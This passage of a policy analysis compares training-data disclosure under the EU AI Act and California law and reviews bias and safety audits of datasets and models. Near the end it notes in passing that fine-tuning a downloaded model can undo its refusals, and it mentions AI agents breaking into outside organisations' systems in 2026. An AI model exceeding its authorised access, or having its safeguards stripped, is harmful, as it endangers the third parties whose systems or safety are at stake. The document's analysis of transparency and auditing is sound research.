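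| Anything else, such as human feedback | A description in words | Ratings from paid reviewers |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that trained on 2 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only those above 60 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books averaging 120,000 tokens each would come to 24 billion, so the developer could describe it in general terms without naming it, even though novelists would probably care about it more than any other dataset.

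Large developers must list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, but small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If Alder qualified for the lower limit, its list would shrink from 3 million domains to 1,000. Each entry gives only the domain, in the form "example.com", so a platform that hosts thousands of blogs can appear as one line.

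The list also covers only websites that the developer scraped or had someone scrape for it. A developer that gets its web text from Common Crawl reports Common Crawl as a public dataset and lists no domains. A private crawl bought ready-made from a data broker also seems to fall outside the list, because it fits the form's category for other private datasets.

The rules for machine-generated data are meant to stop developers from avoiding disclosure by training one model on material they don't want to disclose, having it write new text, and training a second model on that text. If the first model is on the market, the developer must name it and link to its summary. Otherwise, the developer must describe the first model's training data, but only if it knows what that data was and copyright owners or others need the information to exercise their rights.

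The last part of the form covers data processing. EU copyright law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Developers must explain how they respected these opt-outs and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. But the form expressly excludes methods of selecting data to make the model more capable, so Alder would not have to mention the quality filter that discarded 97 per cent of its Swahili pages.

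### Why the form asks more about some sources than others

The European Commission says that, to protect trade secrets, it asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It asks most about public datasets because their contents are already public. It asks least about licensed data because the copyright owners signed the contracts and know about the use. For the same reason, it does not require developers to disclose their data mixture or exactly how they curate their data.

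This reasoning works fairly well for copyright owners, less well for a journalist whose publisher sold its archive without telling her, and badly for bias auditors. The Commission says the summary may also help companies that build on a model to assess how diverse its data is, but they can hardly do that without knowing the proportions of its data sources, the share of each language or the effects of the quality filter.

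Even copyright owners get limited help from the summary. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* points out that they cannot inspect the training data, so the summary is their only routine way to find out whether a developer respected their opt-outs. But the developer describes on the form what measures it took, so a publisher who reads that Alder's crawler obeys opt-outs still cannot tell whether it obeyed hers.

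### California's twelve items

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, video or audio resembling its training data. It applies to systems released since 1 January 2022 that are publicly available in California, whether free or paid. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must comply too if it materially changes how the system works or performs. Developers must post documentation on their websites that includes a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary has to cover:

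1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range;
4. the types of data points, meaning the labels used or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics;
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
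7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation, which turns existing data into artificial data with similar statistical characteristics.

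AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that the legislature kept the same items when it tidied up its codes in 2025.

As written, some of these requirements go further than the EU's. Alder would have to identify the sources or owners of its licensed news, say whether its data includes personal information and give the purpose of its quality filter. But the law does not define "high-level summary", and a developer could argue that a sentence on each item is enough. The law also does not specify whether developers must answer for each dataset or for all of them together. It does not define a data point either, so Alder could report 10 trillion tokens or 9 billion documents.

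California provides no standard form, which undermines one of the law's purposes. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the bill was meant to help people compare competing systems and correct for their shortcomings.

California's law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, as well as defence and national-security systems available only to federal bodies. It covers only systems for members of the public, a term that excludes a company's affiliates and a hospital's medical staff. It makes no exception for trade secrets, and the AI company xAI has challenged it in court.

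AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) discusses enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats breaches of other laws as unfair business practices. Under that law, the attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they have lost money or property, which would be hard to prove in a case about a vague training-data summary. A court would also have to decide what counts as one violation. If each deficient document counted as one, the penalty would be trivial for a large developer.

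### What the AI Office can see in confidence

EU developers must be ready to tell the regulator much more than they tell the public. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents. For training data, these include:

- its type, origin, scope and main characteristics;
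- the number of data points;
- how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it;
- how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, where applicable.

Alder would therefore have to document its quality filter for the AI Office even though it could leave the filter out of its public summary. But Annex XI doesn't specify how detailed the documentation must be, so it is unclear whether Alder would have to record how much text the filter discarded in each language.

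Developers give this documentation to the AI Office only when it asks, whereas chemical and drug companies routinely file theirs before they sell a product. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence must provide the public summary, but they do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. The developer does not have to justify treating the information as secret, which is sensible because the regulator can still read it. However, early deletion could make it harder to compare a developer's later answers with its earlier ones.

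Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it, and it can ask for access to the source code. The article on testing does not mention training data, so the AI Office would probably have to use its power to demand information to obtain the data. It can order a developer to correct violations and, in serious cases, to withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also fine a developer for giving it false or misleading information.

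But the Commission says the AI Office will not check summaries work by work. A novelist who suspects that Alder trained on her book without disclosing it in the summary cannot expect the AI Office to check.

### Data standards for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Companies must document where the data came from and how they prepared it, look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Authorities can get full access to the training and test data if they need it for their work. This access corresponds to level 2c in the taxonomy of Shen and colleagues.

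The EU has postponed these duties, which are the strongest European rules on biased training data. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 10 may also be hard to apply to systems built on general-purpose models. A company that fine-tunes Alder's model to rank job applicants can examine the examples it added but not Alder's 9 billion documents, which may be the source of much of the bias. Alder has to give such companies some documentation about the type, origin and curation of its data, but not the data itself.

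### Proposals for lists of individual works

In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an itemised list of copyrighted works, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's intellectual property office could act as an intermediary and notify the owners. If a developer failed to provide full transparency, courts would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless it proved otherwise.

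The resolution states that merely naming the third-party content a developer used does not reveal a trade secret under EU law. This is right for a single well-known website but doubtful for a full list, since a collection of public items can be a trade secret. The legal affairs committee was more cautious elsewhere in its draft, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), where it wanted AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling, but with due regard for trade secrets.

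The resolution is not binding. The European Commission defends its form in its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), but says it will explore whether copyright owners need additional ways to get information. It is also finishing a study of a possible opt-out register that would identify works by digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a work's content. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on AI and copyright in September, with responses due by 3 November.

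California considered a similar idea in AB 412. The version of 28 May 2026 would have required developers to keep a list of the registered copyrighted works in their training data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replied that nobody could compile such a list, because the US Copyright Office has no system for mass automated searches (EFF, 2026). Many photographs and newspaper articles are also registered in groups, with little information about each item, and an owner may register a work after the developer has searched for it. EFF added that software companies can register code without revealing it to the public. It also warned that small and non-commercial developers, unlike large companies, could not afford the lawyers to deal with such a law.

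EFF's argument against a list of registered works is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to the European Parliament's proposal. Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so a developer would have no register to search. The difficulty is working out the legal status of each item, which a list of addresses would avoid. Alder could list the addresses of all 6 billion web pages in its data without knowing who owns them, but the list would also show competitors exactly what Alder had selected.

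The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026), as amended on 30 June, dropped the standing list and would instead have given copyright owners a legal right to a membership query. An owner could send a developer the registration numbers of her works, and the developer would have 30 days to search its training data and tell her which of them it had used. The search would have to catch excerpts, altered copies and copies in other file formats. An owner who got no answer could give the developer 30 days to comply, then sue for $1,000 a day, or her actual losses if they were higher.

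BSA (2026), a software industry group, objected that a registration record usually contains little more than a title, an author and a date. A developer cannot compare that with its training data, and the Copyright Office issued more than 441,000 registrations in 2023 alone. The bill partly addressed this problem by allowing developers to ask for any other information they reasonably needed. They could not insist on a copy suitable for training a model, but an owner could perhaps have supplied a digital fingerprint or a low-resolution image instead.

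EFF also argued that copyright owners can already go to court, as more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies show. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the bill, replied that many artists cannot afford to sue. Under AB 2013, a lawsuit remains the only way to find out whether a developer used a particular work. Winning can be especially hard for little-known artists, because similarity alone does not prove copying and they may have no evidence that the developer ever had their work. Opponents also said that the bill conflicted with federal copyright law. The committee thought the bill did not create a rival form of copyright, since it would not stop anyone from training on a work, but the committee could not rule out that a court would find some other conflict.

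The California Assembly passed an earlier version of AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The bill stalled in a Senate committee in August 2026 and could no longer pass that session.

In Congress, Adam Schiff proposed in 2024 that developers send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a model. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced another bill, the TRAIN Act, in July 2025. It would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused, courts would presume it had copied the work. The TRAIN Act was evidently still not law in June 2026, when the Judiciary Committee described a lawsuit as the only option.

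### Five sets of rules compared

| | Chemicals (US) | Drugs | Food (US) | AI (EU) | AI (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is secret? | The company claims secrecy and EPA can reject the claim | In Europe, the company proposes redactions and EMA decides. FDA redacts its own reviews | Law fixes what the label must show, and the company decides on the rest | The Commission decided in advance, through its form | In practice the developer, by choosing how general to be |
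| Must the company justify secrecy? | For some claims, including the name of a chemical on sale | In Europe, for each commercial redaction | No | No, except for gaps about older models | No |
| Does secrecy expire? | After ten years for claims that need reasons, unless renewed | In Canada, for most trial information, at the final decision. Not for manufacturing details | No | No | No |
| What can never be secret? | Health and safety studies, apart from some details | In Canada, most trial information after the final decision | Major allergens and most ingredient names | The items on the form, such as large public datasets and top domains | The twelve items, in summary |
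| What does the regulator see? | The chemical, its production and any test results, before manufacture | Trial results and the manufacturing process, before sale | The label, but often not the recipe or safety evidence | The public summary, and more on request | Only what the public sees |

Neither AI law has a procedure for challenging secrecy. The Commission weighed the interests once, when it designed the form, and no one reviews whether Alder's mixture is valuable or already well known. This saves a lot of work, but it also protects information that does not deserve protection.

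Training-data rules could not copy the chemical system exactly. A molecule has one structure, but Alder's training data has 9 billion documents, and each new version of the model may use a different set. EPA decided fewer than 11,000 cases in almost nine years, so no agency could review the claims if Alder had to justify secrecy separately for each of the 27 million domains missing from its list.

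Ten years is also far too long to protect a secret in AI. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, only in 2017. If Alder kept a mixture secret until 2036, it would be of little use to auditors or rivals by then.

The contents of a dataset also concern more people than a molecule does. A chemical company usually invented the molecule whose name it hides, but other people wrote much of Alder's data, for other purposes, and may have rights in it. Even a tiny part of the data can matter a great deal. A Swahili speaker, for example, may depend on the 0.02 per cent of Alder's web text that is in Swahili.

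The chemical model is more useful for facts about the dataset as a whole. Once Alder finishes training a version of its model, that version's mixture is a short list of fixed numbers, and so are the shares of pages that each filter removed. Alder could justify keeping these few facts secret, and a regulator could review the claim and set an expiry date for it.

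## What AI developers have published so far

In August 2025, the EU began requiring AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the leading developers did not use the official form at first. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, it described the training data in one sentence that mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and staff. Google and Mistral each wrote about a paragraph for the models they released later that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, reprinted all three passages.

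Anthropic's disclosure was similar. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on how much they publish. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's Claude 4 documentation on how the company acquires its data. The documentation describes "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet" plus data from third parties, paid contractors, users who opted in and Anthropic itself.

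### The first five summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for completed forms in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a document Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model; the document resembled the form but lacked its title.

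The researchers scored each document on up to 242 measures, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Each document earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points per measure, weighted by the measure's importance. The points counted towards two scores: transparency, which covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness, which covered accessibility and ease of understanding.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
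|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft often gave no answer or an irrelevant one. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, the company said that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

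These scores are less exact than they look. One researcher scored every document and a second then reviewed the scores with the first, so their lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that two people scoring separately would have agreed. The team chose the weights itself and did not ask copyright owners or privacy groups whether the summaries were useful to them. It also treated the form's optional fields as compulsory, so a developer could lose points for omitting information the law did not require. The researchers judged the documents, not the training data, so a high score for correctness does not mean that the answers are true.

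Developers with simple data also had an easier test, because the team skipped questions that did not apply. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the form has very few questions about that. OpenAI has to describe crawled, licensed, purchased, user and machine-generated data, and can lose points on each.

### Eighty summaries by December 2026

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept grading summaries by the same method. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By 2 December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none.

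| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
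| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

The first four developers in the table are small and open. Openness about data seems to explain the gap between them and the rest better than size does. NVIDIA, which gives away some of its training datasets, got a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. DeepSeek's summary has the lowest transparency grade in the table, even though anyone can download its models.

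The AI Accountability Lab calls the count of 46 missing summaries preliminary. It may be too high, because one summary can cover several versions of a model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if it built Sol from Luna. The count may also be too low. In August the lab reported finding no summaries from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi or Moonshot, which had all recently released models, but in December none of the five appeared on either list.

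### Three developers' answers to the same questions

The form lets readers compare developers question by question. The table below draws on the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the open model Apertus 1.5, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

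| Question | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much text? | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion | More than 10 trillion |
| Which large public datasets? | 18, with links | Common Crawl | Common Crawl and unnamed "specialized datasets" |
| Which languages? | More than 1,000, with links to the datasets | English, EU languages and others | Seven examples |
| Any licensed data? | No | "Other" | Yes |
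| Which crawler? | Used one, no name | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Which domains did it crawl most? | No answer | Types of website | Types of website, and ".com, .org, and .net" |
| Any user data? | No | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, from users who allow it or send feedback, and from staff |
| Which models produced synthetic data? | Used some, no names | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed others | Types of model |

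An answer to the question about domains would help website owners most, but none of the three gave one. OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of the top 10 per cent of its domains. Anthropic also gave categories, plus three domain endings that together cover a huge part of the web. A newspaper could not tell from either answer whether its site was in the company's data.

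Even the Swiss National AI Institute, the open developer, gave no details about crawlers beyond ticking "yes". *Apertus v1.5*, an undated assessment by AI Accountability Lab, points out this gap and grades the summary C and C+, though the lab's December tracker shows B+ and A+. The institute's omission does less damage than OpenAI's because anyone can download and inspect most of the datasets the institute names.

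OpenAI ticked text, images, audio and video in its list of public datasets but named only text from Common Crawl. If no public image dataset passed the form's 3 per cent threshold for naming, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3 per cent each would total only 99 per cent. The same goes for audio and video. This is possible, but the AI Office could reasonably ask OpenAI to confirm it.

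The leading labs' summaries contain more than the old one-paragraph descriptions. OpenAI disclosed that it used more than a million hours each of audio and video, and that it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its earlier models. Anthropic disclosed that it trains on its employees' use of unreleased models, and that some of its data comes from "acquired physical texts". A novelist might suspect that this means printed books, but she cannot tell which ones.

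### Missing dates and vague wording

The same gaps recur across the industry. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new snapshots of the web, and a publisher who knew which ones a developer had used could check them for her own pages. No developer had listed the specific websites it crawled. Mistral and some others had not named their crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

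OpenAI did date its own crawling, but the dates are puzzling. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the period as "Approximately 2018 – December 2025", while the summary for GPT-6 Astra gives "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026". Both name the same crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so either someone else collected the oldest pages or the dates refer to something other than GPTBot's visits. Apart from the dates and the models that generated synthetic data, the two summaries are almost identical, so an auditor could not tell from them how the data changed between the two models.

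Vague words weaken many of the remaining answers. OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters and keyword rules, which leaves open whether it used any particular one. When asked for the latest date of collection, it writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which gives no end date for the rest. Anthropic also uses "some data" in its answer to that question. The invented developer Alder's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted works is therefore quite realistic.

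The grades do not always reflect how little an answer contains. In the lab's assessment *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's section on private datasets scored 100 per cent for usefulness because only ease of understanding counted there. The section describes the data as covering "diverse domains and content types". It scored only 35 per cent for transparency, so the two scores are best read together.

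The documents are also hard to find. OpenAI links its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, and the EU keeps no public register. For *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard had to extract Hugging Face's answers from the source code of an interactive page. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend a central EU website where developers would fill in the form online. That would make the summaries easy to find and could also stop developers from leaving required fields blank. Maynard also noticed that SmolLM3, a small model, falls into the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the band no longer separates small models from large ones.

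California's law, AB 2013, does not fill these gaps. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. A summary under AB 2013 might give her a dataset's source and collection dates, but she would have to search the source herself, which she could do only if it is public.

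### Why developers disclose so little

One explanation is that developers were waiting for enforcement and for each other. Open Future suggested in December 2025 that they were playing a "game of chicken" in which nobody wanted to publish the first full summary. The timing supports this, since the number of known summaries rose from five in January 2026 to 39 in the week after enforcement began. Some of that increase came from new models, but months earlier Google and OpenAI had already released models that needed a summary. Waiting does not explain why the summaries were still thin after every major lab had published one.

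Unclear rules may have caused some of the delay. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out the requirements. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of the "top 10 percent" rule. Blankvoort and colleagues also struggled to work out what an ideal answer to each question would be, and they want the AI Office to publish a guide. But uncertainty about whether to list 1 million domains or 3 million would not explain listing ".com" as one of them.

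The same three researchers write in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that developers also became more secretive to gain an edge over competitors and to avoid legal liability. They point out that small teams completed the form without much trouble, so large companies can afford to do it. This answers complaints about cost but not about secrecy, since most of those teams had decided to publish their data anyway.

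Open Future doubts that developers have much to keep secret. It argues that all the major developers train on roughly the same public web, so full summaries would list nearly the same domains, and that companies may be reluctant to make this obvious. Nobody can test this claim until at least two of them publish their lists. If Open Future is right, the lists have little value as trade secrets, because each company already knows roughly what is on the others'. The data mixture could still be valuable, but developers do not have to disclose it on the form.

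In the summaries compared above, OpenAI and Anthropic gave vaguer answers than the form requested, and neither mentioned trade secrets. The AI Office therefore has no confidentiality claim to accept or reject, as a regulator would if a chemical company made one.

OpenAI publicly presents itself as cooperative. It says on its help page that it publishes the summaries "in accordance with our obligations", and it promises in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to "keep strengthening our compliance approach". But its answer about domains has not improved so far. OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5.5 in July 2026, just before enforcement began, and for GPT-6 Astra in September.

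### What the AI Office has asked for

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about systemic risk for developers of the most capable models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers before the Office, describes its approach before August as very cooperative. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

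The AI Office sent its best-known requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems in two incidents in the summer of 2026. It did so after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". They have little to do with training data, but the AI Office could send a similar request over a training-data summary that names no websites.

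On 2 December the AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, said the AI Office was still investigating whether the summaries comply. The AI Office has opened one online tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. A publisher can use the complaints tool to report that a summary names no websites, since anyone who reads the summary can see this. But if a developer falsely ticked "no" for user data, the AI Office would probably need a whistleblower or the developer's records to find out.

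## What bias audits and safety audits need to know about the data

Many auditors would lack facts they need, such as what a quality filter removed, even if a developer answered every question on the EU form fully and truthfully. Other auditors need no training data because they can find the harm by testing the model. Past audits show how much auditors' needs vary.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

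In the 2010s, many US hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

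The researchers had records from one large hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. For each patient they could see the score, the insurance data that went into it and later medical results. They also knew the label, the quantity the developer had trained the software to predict, which was the patient's medical costs in the coming year. The software did not use race as an input. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Software that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

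Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the software on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The developer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

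This audit needed medical records, which the hospital held, and the fact that the software predicted costs, which would fit in a level 1a description. It did not need the developer's training set. More representative training data would not have solved the problem, because the costs themselves reflected unequal care.

Later work suggests that auditors can find such a problem with few records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* found that a method for picking the least biased label worked on 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data. Auditors may also want a list of the inputs, because the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of risk factors in the same case.

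For a chatbot, the closest thing to a label is a human rater's judgement of its answers. An auditor of Alder, the fictional developer, should therefore ask for the instructions it gave its 2,300 raters before asking for the ratings. If the instructions told raters to prefer formal English, that could explain much of any bias the auditor finds.

### A web filter that removed minority dialects

The audit of the web corpus C4 that Islam and Zaman cite needed much more. C4's creators took one snapshot of Common Crawl and cleaned it in several steps. One step discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with this step (365 million documents) and without it (395 million) and compared the two versions.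 They estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model.

| Estimated dialect | Share of documents the word list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The dialect labels are rough, because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets and the documents are web pages. But the researchers also examined 100,000 of the removed documents and found that only 31 per cent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

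An auditor who saw only the finished corpus would have found very little African American English, but would not have known that the word list had removed 42 per cent of the text in that dialect. Given only the removal rates, the auditor could have blamed the word list for the whole shortage. The published figures imply that the dialect's share would have been about 0.11 per cent without the list, instead of 0.07, so most of the shortage came from the web itself or from other cleaning steps.

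Full access to the training data (level 2c in Shen and colleagues' taxonomy) would not have been enough for this audit, because the training data excludes the documents the developer removed. The auditor also needs a sample of those documents, so the audit is impossible if the developer has deleted them.

C4's word list and processing scripts were public, so secrecy was not a problem. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) argues that publicly available filtering tools are unlikely to be trade secrets, and that information about filtering helps outsiders judge how a developer tries to prevent discriminatory outputs. Alder's quality filter is a harder case because Alder built it, but an auditor could compare samples of the kept and rejected Swahili pages without seeing the filter's code.

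### Counting people in image datasets

The non-profit LAION publishes huge lists of links to web images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators. Anyone can download the lists, so researchers have audited them at several levels of detail.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a larger dataset contained a higher share of hateful text. The researchers lacked the computing power to check every caption, so they sampled 3.2 million from LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-caption pairs, and 12.8 million from a set of about 2 billion. A program scored each caption for hate, aggression and attacks on particular groups. It flagged up to about 0.6 per cent of the captions in the smaller dataset as hateful and 0.7 per cent in the larger one. The researchers put the overall increase in hateful content at nearly 12 per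 cent. The program makes mistakes, but the samples were easily large enough to show that it flagged a higher share of captions in the larger dataset.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) analysed every image-text pair in the dataset whose image they could still download, 376 million in total. Their software found people in the images and labelled the apparent gender and race of about 200 million of them. Men and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with crime-related content. Two people checked 648 of the labels. They agreed with each other on race only slightly more often than they agreed with the software, so some of the uncertainty comes from the categories themselves.

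Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with two kinds of model trained on it: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. They counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A simple formula based on those counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias. This is good evidence that much of the bias came from the data, though it does not prove that changing the data would remove that much bias. The other 30 to 40 per cent may have other explanations, such as less direct patterns in the data or the way the developers trained the models.

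That audit needed far more than a small sample because many relevant words are rare. A word that occurs in one caption in 100,000 appears about 4,000 times in LAION-400M, which is enough to compare men and women. A random sample of 10,000 captions would probably not contain it.

### What outsiders have learned from models alone

Some of the best-known bias audits used no training data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender, using photographs of politicians. The systems misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, but one misclassified darker-skinned women 34.7 per cent of the time. Researchers also tested GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, by giving it prompts that included the word "Muslim". Birhane and colleagues report that 66 of 100 continuations were violent.

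These audits measured what the systems did to people, and the developers did not have to disclose any data. An auditor who wants to know whether Alder's chatbot gives worse medical advice in Swahili should ask it medical questions in Swahili. Reading the training data would be slower and would not show how the model answers.

Tests of this kind usually show that a bias exists but not where it came from. Dodge and colleagues tried to show both. They gave 294,000 questions, each comparing two ethnic groups, to a model trained on C4, and found that the model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". They then counted emotional words in the C4 paragraphs that mentioned each group. Near "Jewish", 73.2 per cent of these words were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". There was no gap in the articles from Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar. The researchers said they had not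 proved that the text caused the model's bias, but the comparison suggests changes the developer could try, such as a different mix of news sources.

### Whether a developer removed dangerous knowledge

Safety auditors want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Developers usually train their models to refuse requests for such help, but anyone who can download a model can train it further and undo the refusals. Developers could address this by removing the relevant text before pretraining, so that the model never learns the facts.

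O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small model reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the final stage of training and returned the harmless ones to the dataset. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

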